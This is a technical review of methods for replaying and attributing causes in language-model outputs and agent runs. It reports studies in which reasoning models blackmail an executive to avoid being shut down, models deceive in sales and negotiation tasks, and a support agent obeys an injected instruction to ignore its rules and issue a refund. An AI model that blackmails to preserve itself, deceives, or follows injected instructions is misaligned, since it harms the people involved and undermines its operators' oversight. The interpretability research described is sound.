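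For a language model, though, the operator can settle the matter by building the sampler. If the program uses Gumbel-max and records its random numbers, the replay is correct about that program. If it used another sampler, a Gumbel-max replay is only a guess about it. Chatzi and colleagues tried a line-and-point sampler, and its replays were further from the original texts, though still closer than fresh samples. So two agents with identical probabilities for every output can differ in what they would have written. This makes it awkward to judge an agent by such a replay, because the difference comes from software that doesn't affect how either agent tends to behave.

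Experimenters can choose how a model's tokens are sampled, but they can't choose how the rest of the world generates its randomness. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and learned a treatment policy from their records, leaving out blood glucose and diabetes. They then inferred each patient's noise and replayed the illness under the new policy. In about 10% of the records, the patient had died but, according to the replay, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In fact, the new policy was much worse than the old one. In one replay, it stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The same problem arises in an agent's run whenever the replacement leads to a web page or a customer's reply that the original run never produced.

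### Forking tokens

Another kind of experiment measures where in a text the likely outcomes change, without holding the noise fixed. It is therefore interventional and needs no assumption about the noise. The 2024 forking-paths study by Bigelow and colleagues used GPT-3.5 on 30 items from each of seven tasks. For each token, the researchers tried up to ten alternatives, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each alternative. Analysing one answer used about a million tokens and cost roughly two dollars.

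A statistical test found at least one abrupt shift in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to exam questions from many subjects, and 27% of answers to school mathematics problems. It found none in a simple coin-flipping task. In one physics question, the model wrote an equation that comes to 8.9, the correct answer. It then gave the next digit a 54% probability of being 9 and a 29% probability of being 8, and it answered 9.8. In a mathematics problem, the most likely answer at the start was 21, which was correct. An opening parenthesis later in the text made $3,528 the most likely answer, while the word "by" in the same place made it $504.

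They also estimated how often an answer would reach its end without the sampler drawing a token that leads to a very different set of outcomes. The average ranged from 13% to 33% across the tasks. It was 20% for coin flipping, even though those answers contained no abrupt shift. The two measures differ because the first detects shifts along the text the model wrote, while the second counts tokens the sampler could have drawn, but didn't, that would have led to very different outcomes.

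Thirty continuations give a rough estimate, so some of the apparent instability could have been sampling error. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, tested this with two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 exam questions. They drew 200 continuations for each alternative at every position, which took 1.77 billion tokens in all. Some further analyses used 1,000 continuations instead of 200. They resampled one model at every token and the other, a reasoning model, at every sentence.

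With that many samples, the distribution of final answers changed smoothly along most of a text, apart from sharp jumps at a few forks. The remaining jitter shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as sampling error should. So most tokens have little effect on the outcome, and much of the apparent chaos in small experiments is sampling error, but the forks are real. The models and questions differed from those used in 2024, so this doesn't show how many of the earlier forks would survive a larger sample.

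The later study also reduces the number of samples needed by locating the jumps and averaging over neighbouring positions between them. With 30 samples at every token, this helped about as much as taking seven times as many samples. But it was slightly worse than the raw data for the largest forks, and sampling only every 16 tokens tended to miss forks. The answers were also short, at most 400 tokens for the first model and 1,536 for the second. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens in a run, 30 continuations from every position would come to about 150 billion tokens, even without trying any alternatives, and each continuation would have to rerun its tools.

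An opening parenthesis can thus change an answer even though we wouldn't ordinarily call it an action. The experiment shows that the outcome depended on the token, but we need further work to say what the model did differently.

### The bear and the lion

Pona and colleagues object to token replays for a related reason, which they illustrate with an agent that hid from a bear. In the woods, the agent could face the bear (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3). In the jungle, option 2 is to face the lion, and options 1 and 3 are cautious.

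Some invented probabilities show what goes wrong. Suppose the model gives the three options 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the woods, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in the jungle. Without any knowledge of the bear, we would expect it to face the lion one time in five. For the replay to give 2 again, the noise for that token must have been high enough to win in both scenes. At the logits of each scene, this has a probability of

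$$\frac{1}{\max\!\left(\tfrac{0.3}{0.4},\tfrac{0.4}{0.2}\right)+1+\max\!\left(\tfrac{0.3}{0.4},\tfrac{0.4}{0.2}\right)}=\frac{1}{2+1+2}=0.2$$

Dividing by the 0.4 chance of drawing 2 in the woods gives 0.5. Learning that the agent hid from the bear raises the chance that it would face the lion from 20% to 50%.

The calculation correctly describes a sampler whose noise is attached to the symbol "2". But someone who asks what this agent would have done in the jungle wants to carry over its caution, which has nothing to do with the symbol.

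Their remedy, which they call abstract counterfactuals, has three steps. The first is to assign the observed action to a category of meaning, such as cautious or courageous, and infer the noise behind the category instead of the noise behind the token. The second is to apply that noise in the new scene, which gives a category there. The third is to turn the category back into an action. If $y'$ is the new category and $s'$ the new scene, each possible action $a'$ has the probability

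$$P(a'\mid y',s')=\frac{P(y'\mid s',a')\,P(a'\mid s')}{P(y'\mid s')}$$

This keeps the model's relative probabilities for the actions that fit the category. In the example, the agent is cautious with probability 0.7 in the woods and 0.8 in the jungle. If Gumbel-max noise determines the choice between the two categories, an agent that was cautious stays cautious, and options 1 and 3 each get a probability of one half. The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works for models whose logits are private.

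Pona and colleagues first tried this with OLMo-1B, a small model, on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games whose scenes carry labels such as physical harm or deception. In one scene, the model chose option 0, which led to physical harm. In another scene, the token replay made option 0 more likely again, regardless of what that option now meant, while the abstract method favoured the options that led to harm. The second scene also had more options, and the token method had no noise from the first scene for the added ones, so the researchers had to set that noise to zero. They present these games as illustrations and give no overall success rate.

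In the other two tests, the researchers counted how often the most probable category of the text changed. For Bios, they altered GPT2-XL's activations so that it would write biographies of women instead of men, and replayed 250 biographies. For GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments, they changed the last token of the prompt.

| Test and model | Source of the categories | Changed, abstract method | Changed, token replay |
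|---|---|---|---|
| Bios, GPT2-XL | Labelled professions | 4% | 40% |
| Bios, GPT2-XL | A second language model | 12% | 38% |
| GoEmotions, GPT2-XL | Labelled emotions | 2% | 32% |
| GoEmotions, GPT2-XL | A second language model | 27% | 54% |
| GoEmotions, Llama-3.2-1B | Labelled emotions | 5% | 37% |
| GoEmotions, Llama-3.2-1B | A second language model | 41% | 67% |

In one biography, the token replay changed the subject's profession from journalist to attorney, while the abstract method left it unchanged. The two methods produced similar proportions of male and female pronouns, so the abstract method was not simply undoing the change of gender.

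These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the method is scored on how well it preserves the category, which is what it was built to do. A separate measure, which compares the meanings of several replays of the same text, favoured the abstract method in 72% to 82% of cases, but replays can resemble one another and still be wrong about what the model would have written. A change of profession is also not always an error. If making the subject a woman leads a model to write about a different job, that may be what someone studying bias wants to find, and holding the profession fixed would hide it.

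### Who chooses the categories

In the labelled versions, people chose the profession and emotion labels in advance, and a trained classifier applied them. The classifier's F1 score, a common measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.85 for professions but only 0.63 for emotions, so the low rates of change for emotion were calculated from many doubtful labels.

In the other version, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini read samples from the original and the altered setting together and divided them into topics. This saves labelling work, but it makes the categories depend on the comparison. The same original text could fall into one category when the alternative is a lion and into another when it is a river, which would change the description of what the agent actually did.

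Pona and colleagues say that the categories should be neither too coarse nor too fine, and leave the balance to an expert or to the second model. If there is only one category, observing it gives no information, and the replay is a fresh sample. If every option number is its own category, the method becomes the token replay again, and the agent faces the lion. An intermediate category such as "cautious" groups hiding with running away, which is a problem only if lions chase things that run. "Hides under a log" avoids this problem, but the jungle may not have a log to hide under.

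The same difficulty arises with the disk-space agent from the earlier example. Suppose it deleted a folder after making a backup, and we ask what it would have done with another folder. If the category is "deletes the folder", whether the third step includes a backup depends on the model's own probabilities, and with a 0.1 chance of a backup, the replay will usually leave it out. If the category is "deletes with a backup", the replay can keep the backup, but someone has to decide beforehand that the backup was part of what the agent did.

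## Sentences: resampling the reasoning behind blackmail in a test scenario

Sentences are easier to interpret than single tokens such as an opening parenthesis. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses them because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps. They also suit reasoning models, which write a long "chain of thought" before they answer or act. Each sentence stays in the model's input while it writes the rest, so changing one can lead to a different action even if nobody else sees that sentence.

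### The scenario

In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models would use blackmail to avoid being shut down. In the version that Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) adapted for *Thought Branches*, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email for a consulting firm. Alex learns from its inbox that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe and replace it at 5 p.m., and that Kyle is having an affair and fears for his marriage. The session begins at 4:53. The chief executive cannot be reached, and one employee writes that only Kyle can stop the wipe. Alex can send emails, and the prompt gives it a supposedly private scratchpad.

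Several models threatened to expose the affair. But as *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out, the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, so the results don't show how often an agent would do this in ordinary use.

Some of the chains of thought contain sentences like "My primary goal is survival." To test whether such sentences explain the threat, Macar and colleagues used four open reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each model, then had the model continue 100 times from each sentence.

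Another language model sorted the results into six kinds of response, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation. All 80 traces came from one prompt and ended in blackmail, so the study can show what sustained the blackmail in those runs, but not why other runs avoided it.

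### Counterfactual importance

Take a sentence $S$ somewhere in a trace. Let $q(a)$ be the share of runs that end in outcome $a$ when $S$ stays, and $p(a)$ the share when the model writes something with a different meaning in its place. The counterfactual importance of $S$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

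It is zero when the replacement makes no difference to the outcomes, and it grows as the two distributions move apart.

An invented example shows why the replacement must differ in meaning. Suppose that 90% of runs end in blackmail when a certain planning sentence stays in the reasoning. The model then resamples that sentence 100 times. In 60 cases the new sentence repeats the plan in other words, and 54 of those runs end in blackmail. In the other 40 it makes a different point, and 20 of those runs end in blackmail. Counting all 100 runs gives a blackmail rate of 74% and a divergence of 0.10. Counting only the 40 runs with a different point gives a rate of 50% and a divergence of 0.51. The other 60 runs keep the original plan, so they can't show what an alternative would have led to.

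To decide which sentences differ, the researchers use an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers. They compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below the dataset's median, so about half the replacements count as different, however closely they resemble the originals. In *Thought Anchors* the median was 0.8, so a replacement could be fairly similar to the original and still count as different. Similarity of wording or topic is also a poor guide to decisions. "I should threaten Kyle" and "I should not threaten Kyle" share nearly all their words, and an embedding model could easily give them a high similarity score.

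*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) raises two further objections. The first is that the divergence doesn't show whether a sentence makes blackmail more or less likely, so a sentence that raises the blackmail rate from 50% to 90% gets the same score as one that lowers it from 50% to 10%. The second is that when a model almost always writes the same thing at a given point, very few replacements pass the filter, which makes the estimate unreliable. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and give fewer than ten different replacements as an example.

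### When a deleted idea returns

Reasoning models often restore an idea after an experimenter removes it. If the sentence in which the model plans to threaten Kyle is removed, the prompt still contains the affair, the deadline and Kyle's authority, so the model may arrive at the same plan three sentences later. Macar and colleagues measure this tendency, which they call resilience. They resample from the removed sentence's position and find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to it. If the match is similar enough, they resample again from the match's position. The resilience score is the number of rounds that produce a similar enough match.

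They then recalculate importance using only runs in which the idea never comes back. In the invented example, suppose the plan returns in 24 of the 40 runs with a different replacement, and 19 of these end in blackmail. The plan never returns in the other 16 runs, and one of those ends in blackmail.

| Runs compared with the original | Number of runs | Ending in blackmail | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
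| All resampled runs | 100 | 74% | 0.10 |
| Replacement differs in meaning | 40 | 50% | 0.51 |
| The idea never returns | 16 | 6% | 1.9 |

All three rows concern the deletion of one sentence, but only the bottom row removes the plan. Deleting a sentence may not remove the decision it expresses, so an experimenter who stops at the top row could conclude that planning hardly matters.

In the study, importance was fairly uniform across categories when the researchers filtered only the immediate replacement. Planning sentences stood out when the idea had to stay absent. Self-preservation sentences had an effect of only about 0.001 to 0.003 and were the least resilient category in all four models, lasting roughly one to four rounds. If outcomes split evenly between two kinds, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a shift of about three percentage points. Chance alone would typically make two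 batches of 100 runs differ by more than that.

However, the stricter measure has the weakness of selecting runs by what the model writes *after* the branch point. A model can hardly write a blackmail email without planning a threat at some stage, so a run in which the plan never returns almost has to end without blackmail, whereas a model can easily blackmail Kyle without mentioning survival. Part of the gap between planning and self-preservation therefore comes from how the measure selects runs.

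Other evidence without this problem supports the same conclusion. When Macar and colleagues inserted self-preservation sentences into the reasoning, the blackmail rate barely changed. The low score is also more convincing because any plan that emphasized survival was labelled as self-preservation. Planning sentences tended to matter, so including these plans should have raised the category's score.

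Macar and colleagues suggest that the survival sentences are rationalizations of a decision with other causes. They call the result a null finding and say it doesn't settle whether self-preservation influences these models. That caution seems right, because Alex learns about the wipe from the prompt whether or not the model comments on it, and a goal could affect the model's internal activations without appearing in a sentence.

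Du and colleagues show that a prompt can leave the reasoning with little effect on the answer. They asked a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to judge who was in the wrong in 100 everyday moral conflicts. With the ordinary prompt, 58% of responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did. If the blackmail prompt has a similarly strong effect, many individual sentences will look unimportant even when they accurately describe why the model acts as it does.

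A sentence can also state a decision while having little effect on it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate had more influence. For one résumé, it raised the acceptance rate by 7.5 percentage points.

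### Handwritten and resampled replacements

Researchers had often tested the role of a chain of thought by inserting a sentence they had written. These edits are off-policy, since the model would probably not have produced that sentence at that point. Macar and colleagues compared them with on-policy replacements. To get these, they sampled many candidate sentences from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. The sentences might deter blackmail by, for example, expressing doubt, raising ethical concerns or suggesting an alternative.

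They also took off-policy sentences from other models and from the same model in other contexts. All three kinds changed the blackmail rate little. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. The researchers had chosen the five most influential positions in each trace, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

The immediate effects were much less different. The researchers classified how the text changed within 128 characters of each insertion:

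| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, plan unchanged | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

A handwritten doubt changed the plan almost as often as a resampled one but had much less effect on whether blackmail followed. This fits the explanation in Macar and colleagues' March 2026 slides that the model treats an off-policy sentence as foreign or irrelevant and ignores or overwrites it. If so, many of the changes of plan in the table were temporary.

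The comparison mixes two differences, though, because resampled sentences tend to fit the context better and may also make a more specific point. In one run, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that Kyle's lover had his passcode. The resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", and the model turned to emailing the board instead. In another run, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a plain statement of fact about the passcode, and it is hard to tell what "this" refers to. The researchers also had an AI agent construct sentences using the model's token probabilities, but these were still less effective than resampled ones. Making a sentence probable is therefore not enough to match the effect of resampling, but we can't tell how much of the remaining difference comes from relevance.

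The advantage of on-policy replacement doesn't hold everywhere. In mathematics problems, handwritten sentences had no immediate effect in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled ones, and they changed the plan more often. This may be because a correction to an equation makes sense whatever its source. On-policy replacement also can't test a thought that never appears in the samples. If no sample expresses an ethical concern, an experimenter has to write one to test its effect.

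### Calculations and plans

Bogdan and colleagues had earlier shown how much the assumed continuation matters. They ran DeepSeek's R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 10 math problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, for a total of 20 traces averaging 144 sentences.

One method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to state a final answer. Repeating this 100 times before and after a sentence shows how the sentence changes the answers. By this measure, calculations matter most. The other method lets the model finish its reasoning and uses the counterfactual importance defined above. Sentences in which the model plans, expresses doubt or goes back over its work rank highest by this second measure.

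One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and each of the other four digits takes four binary digits. The model first counts four binary digits for all five, which gives 20. In sentence 13, it decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of eventually answering correctly rises sharply. If we force an answer right after sentence 13, the decision appears to have no effect, because the model has not yet done the conversion. A later calculation then appears to cause the improvement, although the model was likely to do that calculation anyway once it had chosen this method.

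The forced-answering ranking reflects what the model can conclude from the text so far, while the resampling ranking reflects where the text is likely to lead. Resampling is more relevant to what an agent would have done, since agents don't normally have to act after every sentence. However, it measures a sentence's total effect, including the effect of everything the sentence leads the model to write later. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes resampling for this and for the amount of computation it needs. It proposes masking earlier sentences instead, to measure their direct effect on a particular later one.

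The ranking was similar for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same problems. But ten problems is a small sample, and later results partly disagree. Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on three sets of mathematics problems. They measured each step's *advantage*, which is how much the chance of reaching the run's final answer rises from just before the step to just after it. This is the contrast $\Delta_u$ from Zhang's survey, with a fresh sample as the reference. In the model's correct solutions in reasoning mode, calculations and expressions of uncertainty, rather than plans, were the steps that most often made a clear difference.

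The smaller model may reason differently, and Du and colleagues split the text at blank lines rather than into sentences. The measures also differ. Suppose a model writes a necessary calculation in 98 of 100 samples and gets the right answer each time, while the other two samples skip it and fail. The calculation's advantage is only $1-0.98=0.02$, because the model almost always writes it anyway. Its counterfactual importance could be very high, but the estimate would depend on only the two runs that skip it.

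Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, argues that a rise in the success rate needs another control. If each continuation has a length limit, a rise may only mean that the remaining work has become short enough to fit. Bulut compared continuations with fresh attempts of the same total length, using 89 mathematics problems and two small models. The earlier reasoning met the criterion for providing something that a fresh attempt could not in only one of the 178 problem-model pairs. Continuing did better than restarting in all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison of long partial solutions, but longer restarts usually caught up. A good plan may therefore save the model time without being the only way to the answer. Bulut allowed continuations only 1,024 tokens of further reasoning, so the objection has less force when they can run to their natural end.

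### Decisions without a decisive sentence

The blackmail study looks for sentences that influence the decision, but some decisions may have no single turning point. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) applied resampling to deception on a much larger scale. They tested four reasoning models in five situations, including selling a car with hidden defects and negotiating a job offer. They never asked the models to deceive, though deception was often profitable. In most of the situations, a program could check the model's claim or choice against the facts, for example by comparing the offer a candidate claimed to have with the real one.

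Merrill and Srivastava sampled 50 continuations at each point they examined and looked for a sentence that raised the chance of deception by more than 30 percentage points. Such sentences resemble the forking tokens that Bigelow and colleagues found. Depending on the model, the sentences appeared in only 16% to 58% of deceptive traces, usually past the midpoint. In the other traces, the chance of deception may have risen in smaller steps or been high from the beginning. Merrill and Srivastava warn that the results depend on the threshold and on how they divide the text. Two sentences that each add 20 points would not count, but joining them with a semicolon could create one that does.

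Other work also finds gradual changes. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it, then removed the hint from the question and gave the model increasingly long portions of each chain. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models agree with a user's mistaken view, based on more than 200,000 continuations from four models. Replacing any one sentence in such a chain of thought may do little, even though replacing all of them would change the answer.

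### Is private reasoning an action?

Du and colleagues call each reasoning step an action, but in reinforcement learning that term can mean anything a policy selects. Kyle receives only the email. If the model considers blackmail, rejects it and sends a polite farewell, it has not blackmailed him. And if two different chains of thought lead to the same email, Kyle's situation is the same.

The March 2026 slides compare a chain of thought to the activations inside a network. On that view, replacing a sentence is more like altering an agent's memory halfway through a decision than like having it act differently. But the on-policy replacements, unlike most altered memories, are ones the model could have produced itself. A planning sentence also resembles Professor Procrastinate's resolution to write his review, since it is private but can change what happens later. The difference is that a model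 may form the same plan again after losing the sentence, in which case the sentence was only one expression of the plan.

For most questions about the blackmail, it makes sense to treat the sentences as possible causes and the email as the action. Whether an agent deserves blame for a plan it never carries out is a separate question. The classification also depends on who can read the reasoning. If a monitoring program reads the scratchpad and stops the run when it finds a threat, writing down the plan has consequences. If an action is defined as whatever the environment reads, the same sentence then counts as an action, even though the model and its text haven't changed.

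## Messages and tool calls: finding the step that caused a wrongful refund

When a support agent pays out money by mistake, the company usually starts from the log of the agent's messages and tool calls. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an agent that receives a customer message with an injected instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls `issue_refund` and writes a polite confirmation.

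The agent had written down its decision to refund the order before it made the call that moved the money. A model that has just written such a decision will usually carry it out, so resampling the call would probably produce another refund. Defining an action as whatever the environment reads would make the call look like the cause, since that is when the money moved. Shah instead looks for the step where resampling could still have changed the outcome.

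### Redrawing one step at a time

At step $k$, the agent's state $s_k$ consists of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The agent samples an action $a_k$ from its policy given $s_k$, and the environment returns a result. When the run ends, a scoring function assigns it 1 if there was a wrongful refund and 0 otherwise.

To test step $k$, Shah's program keeps the earlier steps as they were, restores $s_k$, draws step $k$ again from the same policy and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times and compares the share of wrongful refunds with the outcome of the original run. The program can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history or swap in another model. For example, removing the injected instruction from the history would test whether the instruction caused the refund, rather than which of the agent's steps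 did.

Steps that had nothing to do with the refund also show effects. Suppose the agent always looks up the order in the same way, then decides to refund it 60% of the time, and always carries out its decision. Let $B_k$ be the probability of a wrongful refund when the agent redraws step $k$ and everything after it. Then $B_k$ is 0.6 for the lookup, 0.6 for the decision, and 1 for the call and the confirmation. Redrawing the lookup prevents 40% of the refunds, but only because the agent then makes the decision again.

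Shah's solution is to pick the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which Shah calls the point of commitment. In this example that step is the decision, since redrawing anything later never helps.

Another solution is to compare neighbouring steps, since $B_k$ alone can't measure what the actual action $a_k$ contributed. Every run behind $B_k$ replaces $a_k$, while those behind $B_{k+1}$ keep it and redraw only what follows, so the difference $B_{k+1}-B_k$ isolates its contribution. This is the advantage that Du and colleagues measured for reasoning steps. The difference is 0 for the lookup, 0.4 for the decision and 0 for the call.

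The latest-step rule also depends on how many continuations the experimenter runs. Suppose the agent abandons the refund in 2% of draws even after deciding on it. With 20 continuations from the call, there is a two-thirds chance that none avoids the refund, which would make the call look irrelevant. With 1,000 continuations, about 20 will avoid it, the interval will exclude zero, and the rule will select the call instead of the decision. Requiring a minimum effect size would prevent this, but someone would have to choose that minimum.

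Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step process in which the middle step determined the outcome, and the rule selected that step. For failures that require two bad steps together, Shah divides the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. These tests show that the calculations work when the causal structure is known and simple, but they don't show that the calculations work on a real support agent.

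### Earliest, latest and irreversible steps

The Who&When benchmark (2025) defines the decisive error differently. Its annotators looked for the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as

$$i^*=\min\{\,i : Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)})=0\,\}$$

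where $\tilde\tau^{(i)}$ is the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step $i$, and $Z$ is 1 for failure and 0 for success. The reference action is thus a correct action, whether or not the model was likely to produce it. The annotators were experts who judged what would have happened, and they did not rerun the systems.

The two rules can give different results for a slightly different support agent. Suppose the agent should read the refund policy first but does so in only 5% of draws. It always refuses the refund after reading the policy, but if it skips the policy, it decides to refund 60% of the time and always carries out that decision. In the run under investigation, it skipped the policy and paid the refund.

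| Step in the actual run | Wrongful refunds if the agent redraws this step | Wrongful refunds if this step is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the order without reading the policy | 57% | 0% |
| 2. Decides to refund | 60% | 0% |
| 3. Calls `issue_refund` | 100% | 0% |

The 57% is $0.95\times0.6$. Shah's rule selects step 2, the latest step at which a new draw helps. The Who&When rule selects step 1, the earliest step at which a correction helps.

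Redrawing step 1 barely changes the chance of a wrongful refund because the model makes the same mistake nearly every time. Skipping the policy raised that chance by only 3 percentage points compared with a fresh draw, from 57% to 60%, but by 60 points compared with reading the policy. Redrawing is therefore a poor way to find an agent's habitual errors. If the model also decided to refund every time it skipped the policy, redrawing any one step would prevent at most 5% of the refunds, and a small experiment might find no decisive step.

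A third rule selects step 3. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, which looks for the first error from which the run cannot recover. The agent could still refuse the refund until the money moves, so the run could recover from both the skipped policy and the decision. This rule in effect assumes the best possible behaviour after the branch point, as possibilists do, whereas Shah has the agent continue under its own policy.

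Many failures have no irreversible step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They replayed each failed run and searched for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. For one model, 66 of 596 failures, or 11%, contained such a change. The share was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop. In most of the other failures, the agent gave up while the task was still possible.

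For these failures, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step. Since that point is usually near the end, a program that always picks the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time in three of their test sets. On the failures whose decisive step replay could confirm, the same program does little better than chance.

### Testing a correction by running it

An experimenter can also test a correction by executing it. Canale and Soulis (2026) do this in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark built on a simulated online shop. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and proposes one tool call to replace one of the agent's calls. The program restores the shop to its state before that step, executes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original call. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

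The second set of runs is necessary because agents often recover without help. When the program picked a step at random and replayed the original call, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time, even though all 62 runs in the test had originally failed. Without the subtraction, a useless diagnosis could seem to have caused that recovery.

Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Under their scoring, either making it read the policy at step 5 or entering the right amount at step 40 is a valid repair, whereas a benchmark with a single label would accept only one. In the three-step run above, correcting step 1 scores 60 points, because the agent already had a 40% chance of refusing after that step. Correcting step 2 or step 3 scores 100, so the highest-scoring repair need not be at the earliest mistake.

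In one recorded run, the final email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 diagnosing models rewrote the email at step 43. The agent succeeded in every continuation with seven of these rewrites and in four of five with the other two, compared with one of five with the original email. Two other models chose to look up an order at step 34, which raised the agent's successes from none to three of five continuations. One model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, which lowered the agent's successes from three of five continuations to none.

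The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points on average, but none of the differences between models were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A model's agreement with the others about where a run went wrong poorly predicted its ability to repair the run. In 87% of cases, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models most often chose, a higher rate than any other model, but it ranked only eighth at repair.

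The runs in this benchmark came from small models that had repeatedly failed the same task. Canale and Soulis kept only failures from which the agent rarely recovered when they replayed its first irreversible call. These are largely the habitual errors that resampling tends to miss, and correcting the call still repaired about half of them. That is a good reason to use corrections to fix an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent would have made the corrected call itself.

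### How well models can name the step

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. In the 2025 paper that introduced it, the best methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Other methods improved on these results later in 2025 and again in 2026. According to Liao and colleagues, GraphTracer (2025) identified the right step 28% of the time on the hand-built part of the benchmark and 44% of the time on the automatically built part.

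*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps to their sources and consequences. In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, another misread it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method selected step 16. Liao and colleagues trace errors similarly but also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asks recent models to find the error.

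| Method | Tasks | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods in the original Who&When paper | All 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | 126 from automatically built systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | 58 from a hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model on each measure | Automatically built systems | 66.7% | 52.4% |
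| Zheng and colleagues, best model on each measure | Hand-built system | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The percentages Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 tasks, about half the benchmark, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Still, simply prompting a strong model now works about as well as much more elaborate methods did with older models. The position of the labelled step does not explain the scores. According to Naagarajan and Streif, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time on the automatically built systems, and always naming the last step is right 12% of the time on the hand-built one.

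All these scores measure agreement with experts' judgments of what a correction would have done. Even in the final "counterfactual verification" of Liao and colleagues' method, a language model assesses a hypothetical repair. When correcting any one of several steps could have saved a run, a method that names the second of them gets no credit.

*Who&When Pro* avoids relying on such judgments by creating the errors. Its program replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, then injects a mistake. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps the result only if the mistake makes the run fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the labelled step is known to have changed the outcome.

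Models find these errors more easily. Deng and colleagues used GLM-5.2 on 300 of the text runs and identified the exact step 80.3% of the time. When the same model was just shown the whole run and asked for the error, it was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark. An injected mistake may stand out in a run that was otherwise going well, whereas agents that fail on their own often make several related mistakes. The new labels are more reliable, but it is less clear that success on them carries over to ordinary failures.

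### What a saved state has to contain

Rerunning a task from the beginning is a poor substitute for restoring the state. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed tasks in full and got the same failure only 68% of the time, even with the sampling temperature at zero. When they fed the recorded model outputs and tool results back to the system up to a chosen point, they got the same failure 81% of the time. If an engineer changes an early instruction and a full rerun succeeds, the success may have come from some other step going differently.

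Restoring the state also avoids the problem that Zhang found with text logs, which may not determine even the sign of the contrast $\Delta_u$. For example, the refund agent might see fraud warnings that the log leaves out, and refuse when there is a warning but pay otherwise. The log would then contain refusals only from cases with a warning and payments only from cases without one, so comparing them would not show which choice was better in either kind of case.

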